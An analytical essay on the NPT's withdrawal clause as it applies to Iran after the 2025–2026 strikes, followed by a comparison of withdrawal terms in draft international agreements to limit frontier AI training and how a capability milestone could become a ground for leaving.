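On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations, because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. (The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026, but according to the Straits Times, that month's resolution demanded that Iran declare its remaining enriched uranium.) The order matters legally because the attacks cannot have caused a breach that the board had already found.

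The American strikes hit Fordo, Esfahan and Natanz, which all held enriched uranium, according to IAEA information in JURIST's *The Non-Proliferation Regime in Peril* (2025). Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran's official position, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported, was that the law broke no obligation because it suspended the safeguards agreement without ending it. That position is hard to accept because the NPT itself requires safeguards. Iran has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites ever since, but has let them visit some undamaged ones, such as the Bushehr power reactor.

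On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Mukhatzhanova's *War in the Middle East* (2026) describes strikes on military sites and on Iran's political and military leaders. The war also damaged nuclear facilities, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). A month later Malek Shariati, a member of parliament, announced a fast-track bill to leave the NPT, repeal the law that implemented the 2015 nuclear deal, and support new agreements with friendly countries on peaceful nuclear technology. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reported that he quoted Article X as the legal basis. Parliament had not met since the war began, according to Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026), so it could not vote on the bill.

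On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The board had put off that step three times since June 2025, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). On 20 September the state broadcaster Press TV reported that lawmakers had announced a new withdrawal bill (*Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026).

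The pressure grew in November. On the 12th the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints and oversees the supreme leader, called a review of possible withdrawal an "unavoidable necessity", according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). On the 23rd Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said that as soon as the leadership decided to leave, parliament would pass an urgent law giving officials "legal cover" (translated from Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*). The foreign ministry confirmed discussions were under way but said Iran remained a party and was keeping its commitments, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Законопроекты уже готовы*.

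Passing one of these bills would not take Iran out of the treaty. The decision belongs to the Supreme National Security Council, and the supreme leader has the final say. Iran would then have to give three months' notice. The treaty has no rule that an attack ends a country's membership, but one lawmaker, Abolfazl Zohrevand, claimed that this had happened to Iran. In TASS's *Iran actually no longer NPT member after strikes on its nuclear facilities*, he said that the strikes and the killing of Iranian scientists had already "pushed" the country out, so it need not announce anything.

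### Do the attacks meet the conditions?

The Carnegie Endowment said in July 2025 that Iran had a "fairly straightforward case" for using the clause, and the clause's wording seems to support that. It is extraordinary for one of the treaty's depositary governments to bomb another member's inspected nuclear facilities. The bombing also clearly relates to the treaty's subject, since the NPT covers both peaceful nuclear energy and its inspection. Iran could cite attacks that have already happened, whereas Russia relied on a forecast in 2023 and the United States partly did in 2001. Few governments would deny that repeated bombing endangers a country's supreme interests.

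The jurist Mohammed Bedjaoui argued that the American nuclear arsenal and the unfinished Korean War were not extraordinary events that could justify North Korea's withdrawal, because both existed before North Korea joined the treaty. That objection does not apply to the attacks on Iran, because Iran had been a party for 55 years when the bombing began.

Some of the lawmakers' other complaints are weaker grounds for withdrawal. Ebrahim Rezaei, the spokesman for Azizi's committee, wrote on X that the NPT had brought Iran no benefit and had not protected it from attack. The treaty contains no promise of protection, and a general judgement that membership has been useless is not an event. A well-drafted Iranian statement of events would cite only the strikes on nuclear sites.

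*What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* (Joyner, 2012), written before the attacks, makes the fullest argument that Iran is entitled to leave. Joyner concludes from the wording that the withdrawal clause is self-judging, so other governments may criticize a state's reasons but cannot overrule them. He finds nothing in the treaty's purpose or negotiating history against this reading. The only limit he sees is good faith, which he takes to mean that the reasons must be sincere and not a pretext. Iran was then complaining about sanctions, cyberattacks, the killing of scientists and what it called spying by the IAEA. Joyner considered these complaints at least as compelling as the United States' reasons for leaving the ABM Treaty, and no state had challenged those reasons.

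Joyner's argument from the wording is stronger than his argument from the ABM precedent. Russia had its own reasons for not contesting the American withdrawal, so its silence is weak evidence of what the clause permits. The United States would still find it awkward to dispute his conclusion. In a 2007 working paper that he cites, it acknowledged that the NPT gives others "no power to stop withdrawal from taking effect", even if they consider the reasons frivolous.

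Joyner also argues that a defective notice would not invalidate a withdrawal. He borrows a comparison from the lawyer Masahiko Asada. A state that uses force in self-defence must report it to the Security Council, but failing to report it does not make the self-defence unlawful. The comparison is loose, because a state reports self-defence after it has acted but must give notice under the NPT before it withdraws.

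In the 2021 article from the University of Reading, Evans assessed later grounds for leaving the treaty, including the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018, the sanctions that followed, the military incidents of 2019, and the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani in January 2020. He thought Iran's case was arguably more defensible than those of the states that had already used such clauses. But he doubted that the sanctions were closely enough related to the treaty's subject, even though they had crippled Iran's currency and its economy was forecast to shrink by 9.5 per cent in 2019. The strikes of 2025 and 2026 give Iran a ground that is closely enough related.

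### The argument from non-compliance

The case against a free right to leave starts with Iran's conduct. Iran had not answered the IAEA's questions about undeclared sites when the bombing began, and it has not accounted for its enriched uranium since. The principle behind Germany's 2004 proposal implies that Iran should have to resolve both issues before it can leave, but the treaty contains no such condition.

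The board's findings concern Iran's safeguards obligations, which are separate from its promise in Article II not to manufacture or acquire nuclear weapons. Evans concluded in 2021 that Iran had probably never broken that promise. He reads "manufacture" narrowly, partly because the United States rejected a Soviet proposal during the negotiations to also ban "preparing to manufacture" nuclear weapons. On that reading, a state can enrich uranium and do some early weapons research without breaching Article II. With inspectors now shut out, nobody can verify that his conclusion still holds.

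A better version of the argument treats non-compliance as evidence of bad faith. Iran might be using the attacks as a pretext for escaping inspections and building a bomb. There is some support for this in the Assembly of Experts' statement, carried by Tehran Times' *Assembly of Experts calls revision of Iran's defense doctrine an inevitable necessity*, which asked the government to establish "the necessary deterrence capabilities" as well as to examine withdrawal. But senior officials say that Iran still opposes nuclear weapons, and the bombing they complain of did happen. A government may also want a bomb because it sincerely believes that the attacks have put the country in danger, and it would then pass Joyner's test of sincerity.

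Others argue that leaving the treaty would not free Iran from its duties, a view Hussaini (2025) reported a month after the first attacks in *Iran bound by non-proliferation treaty even if it exits, veteran expert says*. Iran would certainly remain responsible for past breaches. It may also remain bound by the Security Council resolutions that ordered it to stop enriching uranium, because those orders do not depend on NPT membership. The resolutions were suspended under the 2015 deal and restored in 2025, but Iran denies that they are in force. On 2 December 2026 its envoy to the United Nations wrote that the resolution endorsing the deal had expired in October 2025 and that all measures under it had ended, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*. That dispute may affect Iran's legal position after a withdrawal more than anything in Article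 X.

### What Iran gains by waiting

On 19 September Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran had not decided whether to leave and that it would depend on Washington's behaviour. According to Prokerala's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on US behavior* (2026), he also said it was in Washington's interest to accept Iran's terms for ending the war, which included the release of frozen assets and an end to the naval blockade. A notice of withdrawal would have to cite events related to the treaty's subject, but a threat to withdraw doesn't have to, so Iran can use it to bargain over money and shipping.

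Iran also has no deadline for acting on its threat. If the Americans had got the 120-day limit they sought in 1963, Iran would have had to cite the attacks of June 2025 as grounds for withdrawal by that October. Without that limit, it can cite them next year or in ten years, although a long delay would make it harder to argue that the attacks were intolerable.

Iran would gain less from leaving the treaty than it might seem, because it already keeps inspectors out of the sites that matter most. Russia was in a similar position after it suspended the CFE Treaty. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. The treaty already requires Iran to allow those inspections, but Iran can demand more in return for them while other governments fear that it will leave and no longer have to allow them.

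Giving notice of withdrawal would put some of Iran's advantages at risk. Russia and China voted against the referral, and the Kremlin has said it does not want Iran to leave the NPT. Iran has also asked the IAEA's General Conference to consider prohibiting attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities under safeguards, according to *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*, an article by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC. That case would be hard to press while Iran was ending its own safeguards. Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, told DW that other countries would almost certainly read a withdrawal as a signal of Iran's intentions.

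Iran has been threatening to leave the treaty for a long time, and threats lose force with repetition. A former deputy foreign minister wrote in 2012 that Iran might have to reconsider its membership. In January 2020 Iran threatened to leave if the remaining members of the 2015 nuclear deal sent its case to the Security Council. Since then Iran has faced the return of UN sanctions, two rounds of attacks and a referral by the IAEA's board, but it has not left. It may never have intended to, or it may be keeping withdrawal as a response to another attack.

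### What others could do in three months

If Iran gave notice, the Security Council would have three months to respond, and its record suggests that this is too short. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, when the permanent members were more willing to act together than they are now. The Council still took five months to make its first binding demand and ten months to impose sanctions. Today Russia or China would probably veto either step.

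Other governments could use the notice period to negotiate, as the United States did with North Korea in 1993. Qatar and Pakistan are already mediating. The IAEA could also keep demanding access, but Iran is already refusing it.

The United States and Israel could also attack again, which makes the notice period dangerous for Iran. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) judged that the American midterm elections had made a new full-scale attack less likely for the time being. A formal notice of withdrawal could easily make one more likely again.

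Nobody outside Iran can say how much the treaty's three months' notice would matter, because nobody outside knows how quickly Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. Before the first attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's measure if enriched further. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but the strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three main enrichment plants.

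Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi complained that the attackers had disrupted inspections and then used the disruption as a pretext for the September resolution, according to Capital FM's *Iran referred to UN Security Council for nuclear non-compliance*. His complaint was fair about access to the bombed sites, but not about the uranium traces, which the agency had been investigating since 2018. The United States helped draft the resolution and says it wants Iran to fulfil its obligations under the NPT, but it also took part in the attacks that gave Iran its best ground for leaving. Washington may have thought the attacks were worth that risk, since a state with ruined enrichment plants has less to gain from leaving the treaty. But Article X applies regardless of who caused the extraordinary events, so a government that uses force to stop another member from cheating may give that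 member a lawful way to leave. If members of an AI agreement bombed or sabotaged a data centre that they suspected of breaking the limits, its owner could likewise cite the attack as grounds for withdrawing.

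## Withdrawal terms in draft agreements on advanced AI

In early December 2026, no binding international agreement limited the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Researchers and campaigners have drafted agreements that would do so, and several borrow the supreme-interests clause. No government has adopted any of them. The drafts show what their authors think a state should have to do to leave, which may be quite different from what a state would accept.

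### What governments have agreed so far

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, adopted a binding treaty on AI in May 2024. Among other duties, its parties must make sure that AI systems do not undermine democratic institutions, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty does not limit how capable AI systems may become.

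The United States and China have agreed only to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, both set up in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) use different terms, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "AI" and the Chinese government does not. Neither text mentions a limit on development.

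Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue's aims included sharing good practice in testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement. Either government could therefore drop it without notice or explanation. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

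The United States and China are still competing over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

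Talks at the United Nations have produced no limits either. On 21 November, a Geneva conference on weapons that can attack without human control agreed to keep working on a possible accord until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reported that Secretary-General António Guterres has asked governments to set up a broader framework for managing AI risks by next year. Goldberg notes in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that governments disagree sharply about what makes AI dangerous, and that richer and poorer countries are particularly divided. That disagreement would make it hard to agree on a milestone.

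### Four drafts

Four proposals include withdrawal terms. All four assume a limit on the computation a developer may use to train an AI system, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning systems above 10²⁴ operations. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban training runs above the same figure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a closely related text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), would also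 ban them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes a limit of this kind as given and asks how the agreement should end.

| Draft | Notice period | Who must receive the notice | Statement of events required? | What the leaving state must give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Six months | The UN Secretary-General | Yes | Nothing |
| If Anyone Builds It | 12 months | The treaty's own agency | No | Large chip clusters and equipment for making chips |
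| Scher and colleagues | 12 months | The coalition's technical body | No | Large chip clusters and equipment for making chips |
| Finke | Four months | Not specified | Not specified | Nothing |

Miotti's withdrawal article is the closest to the NPT's. It keeps the statement of events, but the notice goes to the Secretary-General, as depositary, instead of the Security Council. This is curious because another article of the draft requires parties to report suspected dangerous AI development to the Council. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, so two states could be bound by it while every other country with an AI industry stayed outside. Miotti again called for a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

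### Leaving without the chips

The book presents its treaty as an illustration and states that its drafters are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Members would have to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in facilities that the agency monitors. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

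Article XV of the draft copies the NPT's first sentence on withdrawal almost word for word, including "if it decides" and "have jeopardized". It leaves out the sentence that requires a statement of the extraordinary events, so a departing government would have to tell the agency that it was leaving, but not why. The omission is odd because the draft otherwise makes leaving very hard.

During the 12 months of notice, the departing state must help the agency certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either transfer all its monitored chip clusters, and assets such as advanced chipmaking equipment, to agency-approved control or make them permanently unusable under the agency's supervision. These terms are meant to prevent a state from leaving an AI treaty with the means to train or deploy dangerous AI, as North Korea left the NPT with the plutonium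 it had produced as a member.

The draft also restricts what a state could do after leaving. Only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and members must normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. Even for transfers of chipmaking equipment between members, the agency must first weigh the risk that the receiving state will withdraw. A state that left on these terms would gain little beyond avoiding inspections and no longer paying its share of the agency's budget.

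A government that left in order to build superintelligence would probably have little reason to give up its chips. Keeping them would break the treaty, but the government would already have decided to accept the other members' hostility. The duty to give up chips would work better on a state that left for another reason, such as cost or resentment of inspections, but that state would be less dangerous. The draft relies on the threat of force to stop a state determined to build superintelligence.

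### Protective Actions

The draft calls that force Protective Actions, and it states that a country remains subject to them after it withdraws. They may include:

- cyber operations to sabotage AI development
- intercepting or seizing chip clusters
- military action to disable or destroy AI hardware
- physically disabling particular facilities that directly support AI development.

A member may act when there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else, inside or outside the treaty, is trying or about to try to develop or deploy superintelligence. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the member must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The member must publish a statement of the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for ending it, and may not use the action to take territory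 or change a government. A single member can decide to strike, and the agency's 15-member executive council reviews the action only afterwards.

Members promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or retaliate against it. A state that withdrew would no longer be bound by that promise. The article also invokes the right of self-defence under the UN Charter, and claims that the speed and scale of superintelligence's development may require states to act first in self-defence. An attack on a former member would have to rest on that claim alone, because a treaty cannot authorize force against a state that no longer consents to it. Many governments would reject the claim, since the Charter refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

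A Protective Action against a current member could give it a ground for leaving, just as the attacks on Iran gave it a ground for leaving the NPT. Scher and colleagues, whose agreement contains nearly the same article, cite the strikes of June 2025 as a precedent for it. Other members would reply that the state had agreed in advance to accept such actions, but the withdrawal clause would still leave the decision to the attacked state.

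### The institute's version

Scher and colleagues use almost the same withdrawal article, but their agreement's executive council supervises the process. The United States and China would be the council's only members at first, though other powerful states might join later. A departing state would place its chips under control that the council approves, and the council's members would help oversee their removal. If a third country left, the United States and China would take charge of its chips together. If either of them left before another state joined the council, the other would supervise the removal of its chips alone.

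They chose 12 months to allow ample time to remove the chips and certify the result. For comparison, they cite the Outer Space Treaty, which also requires a year's notice, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires 90 days. They acknowledge that they found no past withdrawal provision that goes as far as their removal duty.

They cite Resolution 1718 as a precedent for acting against a former member, but in that resolution the Security Council used its own Charter powers to impose sanctions on North Korea. It is not a precedent for a treaty's members to attack a state that has left.

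Scher and colleagues are frank about the limits of the threat. They note that sanctions failed to stop North Korea, and they worry that one country's departure to pursue superintelligence could lead others to follow. They also list stronger measures that they left out of the draft:

- The United States and China could each install switches in the other's chip clusters and use them to shut the clusters off permanently.
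- New chips could carry locks that need regular approval from several countries to keep working.
- Members could keep important hardware in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew.

One of the agreement's drafters has admitted to having little confidence in its specific withdrawal terms, citing a lack of expertise in the subject. The agreement relies more on making membership attractive than on these terms. Members could keep running existing AI systems on monitored chips, while the coalition would use export controls to keep chips from everyone else. This would give most countries a strong reason to stay, but it would give a weaker one to the United States, whose companies design many of the chips.

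### Finke's case for four months

Finke imagines an agreement that the NATO countries and China have signed, but some countries with much less AI capacity have not. The agreement caps the computation used in training, and members cannot switch off one another's chips. He calls a condition for raising the cap a "relaxation condition" and compares seven types against four criteria.

He rates withdrawal for extraordinary events as follows:

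- **Accuracy: low.** An accurate condition is met when the members have dealt with the risks of AI, and not before.
- **Verifiability: low.** A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether it has been met.
- **Preservation of sovereignty: high.** The condition leaves each state free to change its mind.
- **Precedent: medium.** Many treaties contain the clause, but governments have disputed its use.

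The first two ratings follow from the clause's purpose. A government's decision that it is in danger gives other governments very little evidence about whether AI has become safe to develop. The clause does worst on accuracy, which Finke considers the most important criterion. He ranks sovereignty second. A fixed time limit also rates low for accuracy, but high for verifiability.

He still includes the clause because of the countries outside the agreement. In his scenario, one that has been far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre. The members need to be able to stay ahead of it. The fastest plan for a frontier data centre that draws about a gigawatt allows 12 months for construction, but developers have completed a frontier facility in around four months. If a member gives four months' notice when the outsider starts building,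 the member can leave the agreement at about the earliest date the outsider could finish.

American negotiators had a similar concern about China in 1963. Finke's calculation assumes that the members notice the construction at once. If they find the site halfway through, the outsider could finish first. He also warns that construction may get faster, which would make four months too long for his purpose.

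Four months would be short for a treaty notice period. Finke places it at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements. But his proposal would require one month more warning than the NPT, whose notice period is three months, not the six given in his survey of earlier treaties.

Under the agreement he recommends, the cap would last five years, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for raising it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end.

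Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could realistically develop frontier AI. He bases this partly on disputes over the clauses in the ABM Treaty and the NPT, and partly on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and guns of warships. But by Finke's own account, any party could end the naval treaty on two years' notice after a minimum term of about 14 years, without giving a reason, and Japan eventually did. The treaty is therefore better evidence for a fixed minimum term than for having no exit.

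Finke suggests that, without a withdrawal clause, a member might still be able to leave if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking it, on the ground that this was a fundamental change of circumstances. That would be difficult to argue, because the Vienna Convention requires the change to be unforeseen, and governments would probably have considered this possibility while drafting the agreement.

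### Two purposes for a notice period

Finke wants the notice period to be short enough, at four months, for a member to be free of the agreement before an outsider catches up, while Scher and colleagues want it to be long enough, at 12 months, for the remaining members to see a departing state disarmed.

Their agreement would be of little use to a member in Finke's scenario. By the time the member's notice of withdrawal expired, the outsider could have finished its data centre, and the member would have given up its own chips. Scher and colleagues expect members to stop the outsider, by force if necessary, rather than leave and race against it.

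A year's notice is also long compared with the current gap between the leading countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. On those estimates, if China secretly broke the agreement and the United States gave notice on discovering it, the United States could lose its lead about halfway through the notice period. It would have quicker remedies, since general treaty law might let it suspend its duties over a material breach, and the agreement would permit Protective Actions. But a government that doubted those remedies would have good reason to refuse a 12-month clause.

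Finke's terms have the opposite weakness, because a departing member would keep its data centres and could start a forbidden training run on the day its notice expired. Its breakout time would be little longer than the training itself. If it had to give up its chips first, as Scher and colleagues propose, it would need to rebuild. On Finke's figures, construction alone could take from four months to a year, and finding new chips would probably take longer if the other members controlled the supply.

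### Agreements that start at a threshold

None of these four drafts relies mainly on dormant obligations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already took about four times the limit of 10²⁴ operations, according to Scher and colleagues, so members would have to hold back as soon as the agreement took effect. The drafters of the book's treaty considered smaller first steps that would only keep open the option of halting AI research later. They advise against waiting because they are not confident that the danger will become much clearer before it is too late.

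Other proposals would tighten the rules in stages. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Scholefield and colleagues, reviews several and recommends a conditional AI safety treaty. Some of the proposals would allow development above a second threshold only in an international laboratory, and some would ban it above a third. Bilge's proposal sets these two thresholds at 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The proposal by Cass-Beggs and others defines its thresholds by whether the risk is "tolerable" or "unacceptable", which leaves much more room for argument about whether AI has reached them. The campaign group PauseAI refers to capabilities beyond GPT-4's, a model from 2023, but acknowledges that capabilities are hard to predict.

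Finke, citing Scholefield and colleagues among others, finds that proposals to limit AI include little on how the limits would be loosened or ended. More recent proposals are less developed. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, calls for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* would require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It is a statement of principles, not a draft treaty, and has no withdrawal terms.

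Finke briefly considers limits based on capability, such as a ban on systems that can copy themselves without human help or do a large fraction of today's mental work. He prefers to limit computation because nobody has yet defined such levels well enough to stop developers from getting around them. His four-month notice period depends on that choice, because he derived it from the time an outsider needs to build a data centre. Under an agreement with a capability milestone, the state most likely to leave might already have its data centres running when its duties began, so construction times would be a poor guide to how much warning the others needed.

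## How an AI milestone could become a ground for leaving

Suppose that governments accept duties that stay dormant until AI reaches a milestone, and that they copy the NPT's withdrawal clause into the agreement. A party that wanted to leave when the milestone arrived could argue as follows:

1. The agreement's main duties begin at the milestone.
2. The arrival of the milestone is an event related to the agreement's subject.
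3. The parties have already accepted in the text that this event is grave, because they made it the point at which development must slow or stop.
4. A state gains most from being free of the limits at exactly that point.
5. The leaving state alone decides whether the event meets the clause's conditions.

If all five are true, the event that starts each party's duties also gives it a lawful way out of them.

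### How well the premises hold

The duties are designed to begin when AI reaches the milestone. A state that cites the milestone as its reason for leaving therefore admits that its own duties have begun, and they continue until the notice period ends. To avoid duties even during the notice period, a state could deny that AI has reached the milestone, but then it could not cite the milestone as its reason for leaving. Its other option is to give notice before AI reaches the milestone.

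The link to the agreement's subject is just as hard to dispute. AI capability mostly rises in small steps, so a government that complained of the general trend would have trouble naming a specific event, as the United States had when it left the ABM Treaty. A milestone would give that government a dated event to cite. The more exactly drafters define the milestone to make clear when duties begin, the better it serves as a ground for withdrawal.

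The premise about gravity is weaker. The parties chose the milestone because they thought unrestricted development beyond it would endanger them all, and they agreed to limits as the remedy. A state that leaves because of that danger is abandoning the remedy. To do so sincerely, it would have to believe that the greater danger lies in being bound while someone else is free, or soon will be. Many governments could believe that. They wouldn't have to show it under the clause, because the test is whether events have jeopardized the country's interests, not whether leaving would make the country safer.

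The premise that the leaving state alone decides has good support. Abram Chayes, an international lawyer, reviewed the clause's conditions in 1972 and concluded that they were "all referred exclusively to the unilateral decision of the withdrawing party" (quoted in Helfer 2005, *Exiting Treaties*). The leaving state must still act in good faith, but other governments would struggle to prove that it privately thought the milestone harmless.

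Whether a state gains most from leaving at the milestone depends on its incentives, which differ from state to state. Helfer separates treaties by who enjoys their benefits. Members of a trade agreement can keep its lower tariffs to themselves, so a state that leaves loses them. Nobody can keep a stable climate from non-members, so a state can leave a climate treaty and still benefit from what the others do. A lower risk of an AI disaster would also benefit non-members, so a small country could leave an AI agreement and still benefit from the others' restraint. A leading AI power probably could not, because its departure would lead its main rivals to stop restraining themselves. Its gain from leaving would have to come from the race that followed.

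### An event that everyone expected

The best legal answer to the argument is that the parties foresaw the milestone, named it in the agreement and settled what each of them would do when it came. On this view, its arrival is not an extraordinary event, because they wrote the agreement to deal with it.

The general rule on a fundamental change of circumstances supports this objection, because it excludes foreseen changes. States have had very little success with that rule even when the change was a surprise. Helfer quotes the lawyer Detlev Vagts, who knew of no court case in which a state had invoked it successfully and no clear example in diplomacy. But a supreme-interests clause does not exclude expected events, so the objection has to rest on the difference between expecting an event and writing it into the treaty as the trigger for a duty. That difference seems important, and a court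 might well accept that an event written into the treaty in this way cannot be extraordinary.

However, the withdrawal takes effect when the notice period ends, whether or not a court or anyone else has ruled on the reasons.

The objection may affect a state's reputation more than its legal position. Helfer argues that a state loses little credibility by leaving a treaty when circumstances have changed, particularly if nobody foresaw the change or if it affects that state more than others. A state that leaves merely to get a larger share of gains the parties had already divided loses about as much credibility, he says, as one that violates the treaty. A state that left an AI agreement at the milestone would look more like the second state, because the parties had bargained over exactly that moment.

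Such a state would try to make its exit look like a response to a surprise. Helfer describes how the United States did this in March 2005, when it left a protocol that let the International Court of Justice hear disputes over foreigners' right to consular help. A State Department official stressed that the Court had interpreted the underlying convention in an unexpected way. He said that the United States would remain in that convention and obey the judgments already issued against it, and pointed out that 70 per cent of the convention's members had never joined the protocol. An AI power could argue similarly if the milestone came years earlier than anyone predicted or the limits cost far more than expected. It could probably also point to important countries that had stayed outside the agreement.

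It is hard to say how much a damaged reputation would matter. The political scientist Averell Schmidt argues that withdrawal damages a state's reputation mainly among its fellow members, who then ratify fewer agreements with it. He tested this on all the treaties registered with the United Nations and on France's departure from NATO's agreement on the status of forces. If he is right, a state that left an AI agreement would damage its reputation most among the governments whose cooperation on AI it might need again. But a government that expected to gain a lasting advantage might care little about its next few treaties.

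### Whose system reaches the milestone

The clause applies in the same way whoever reaches the milestone. To the diplomats who drafted it, that would have made a great difference.

If a non-party reaches the milestone, the situation resembles the one that worried the Americans in 1963, with a treaty that binds its members but not a dangerous outsider. A member that left could easily write an honest statement of events, and most governments would find it credible. Finke's proposal keeps a withdrawal clause for this reason. Members could still choose to stay, as the United States did after China's first nuclear test.

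If another party reaches the milestone, the case resembles the drafters' leading example, a violation by another member, except that there may be no violation. A party whose developers openly reach the milestone before any duty applies has complied with the agreement. The others may still have reason to worry, because if everyone must now stop, the leader keeps the most capable system in the world and the agreement preserves its advantage. A trailing state could sincerely regard that as a threat to its supreme interests. The nearest precedent is the CFE Treaty's separate exit for a lawful build-up by another member, which that treaty's drafters thought they had to state explicitly. If the leader instead continues past the milestone, it is in breach, and the other parties can respond under general treaty law.

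Finally, a state's own developers could reach the milestone, and the state could then cite their success as the extraordinary event. Nothing in the 1963 debates or the NPT negotiations of the 1960s resembles this. The government could say that its new system is dangerous because somebody might steal it or its developers might lose control of it, but those are reasons for more restraint. It would more likely want to leave because a duty to stop would let others catch up, and its complaint would then be about the treaty itself. The ABM withdrawal comes closest, since the United States wanted to build what the treaty restricted.

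General treaty law does little to stop a state from relying on an event of its own making. A state cannot invoke the rule on changed circumstances if its own breach caused the change, but under dormant obligations, a state that reaches the milestone has breached nothing. It could also leave its own success out of the statement of events and describe its rivals' progress instead, as the United States described other countries' missiles in its notes of 2001.

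Governments may also disagree about which of these situations they are in. A company from one country may train a system in another country's data centre. Somebody may steal or publish the finished system, so that several states have it within days. The British and American draft of 1962 had a separate ground for withdrawal over explosions that nobody could attribute. With AI, each party could choose the account that best supported its case for leaving.

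### A worked example with invented numbers

The following numbers are invented. They show how a government's decision might depend on its chances, and they are not estimates of anything.

Suppose that two rival states have reached the milestone, or are about to, and that one of them is deciding whether to leave. Staying in the agreement is worth 3 to it. If it leaves, a race follows. Winning is worth 10 and losing is worth −10. There is also some chance that the race ends in a disaster for both sides, which costs a further 20 whoever is ahead. If *p* is the chance of winning and *q* is the chance of disaster, leaving is worth:

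10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) − 20*q*

| Situation | *p* | *q* | Value of leaving | Better choice, if staying is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An even race | 0.5 | 0.1 | −2 | Stay |
| A clear lead | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4 | Leave |
| A clear lead, but the rival uses the notice period to prepare | 0.65 | 0.1 | 1 | Stay |
| A clear lead and a more dangerous race | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 | Stay |

A state leaves if it has a clear lead but not if the race is even. This supports the premise that a state gains most from freedom at the milestone, but only for a state that is well ahead. The leader may change its mind if the rival makes good use of a notice period, or if there is evidence that the race is dangerous.

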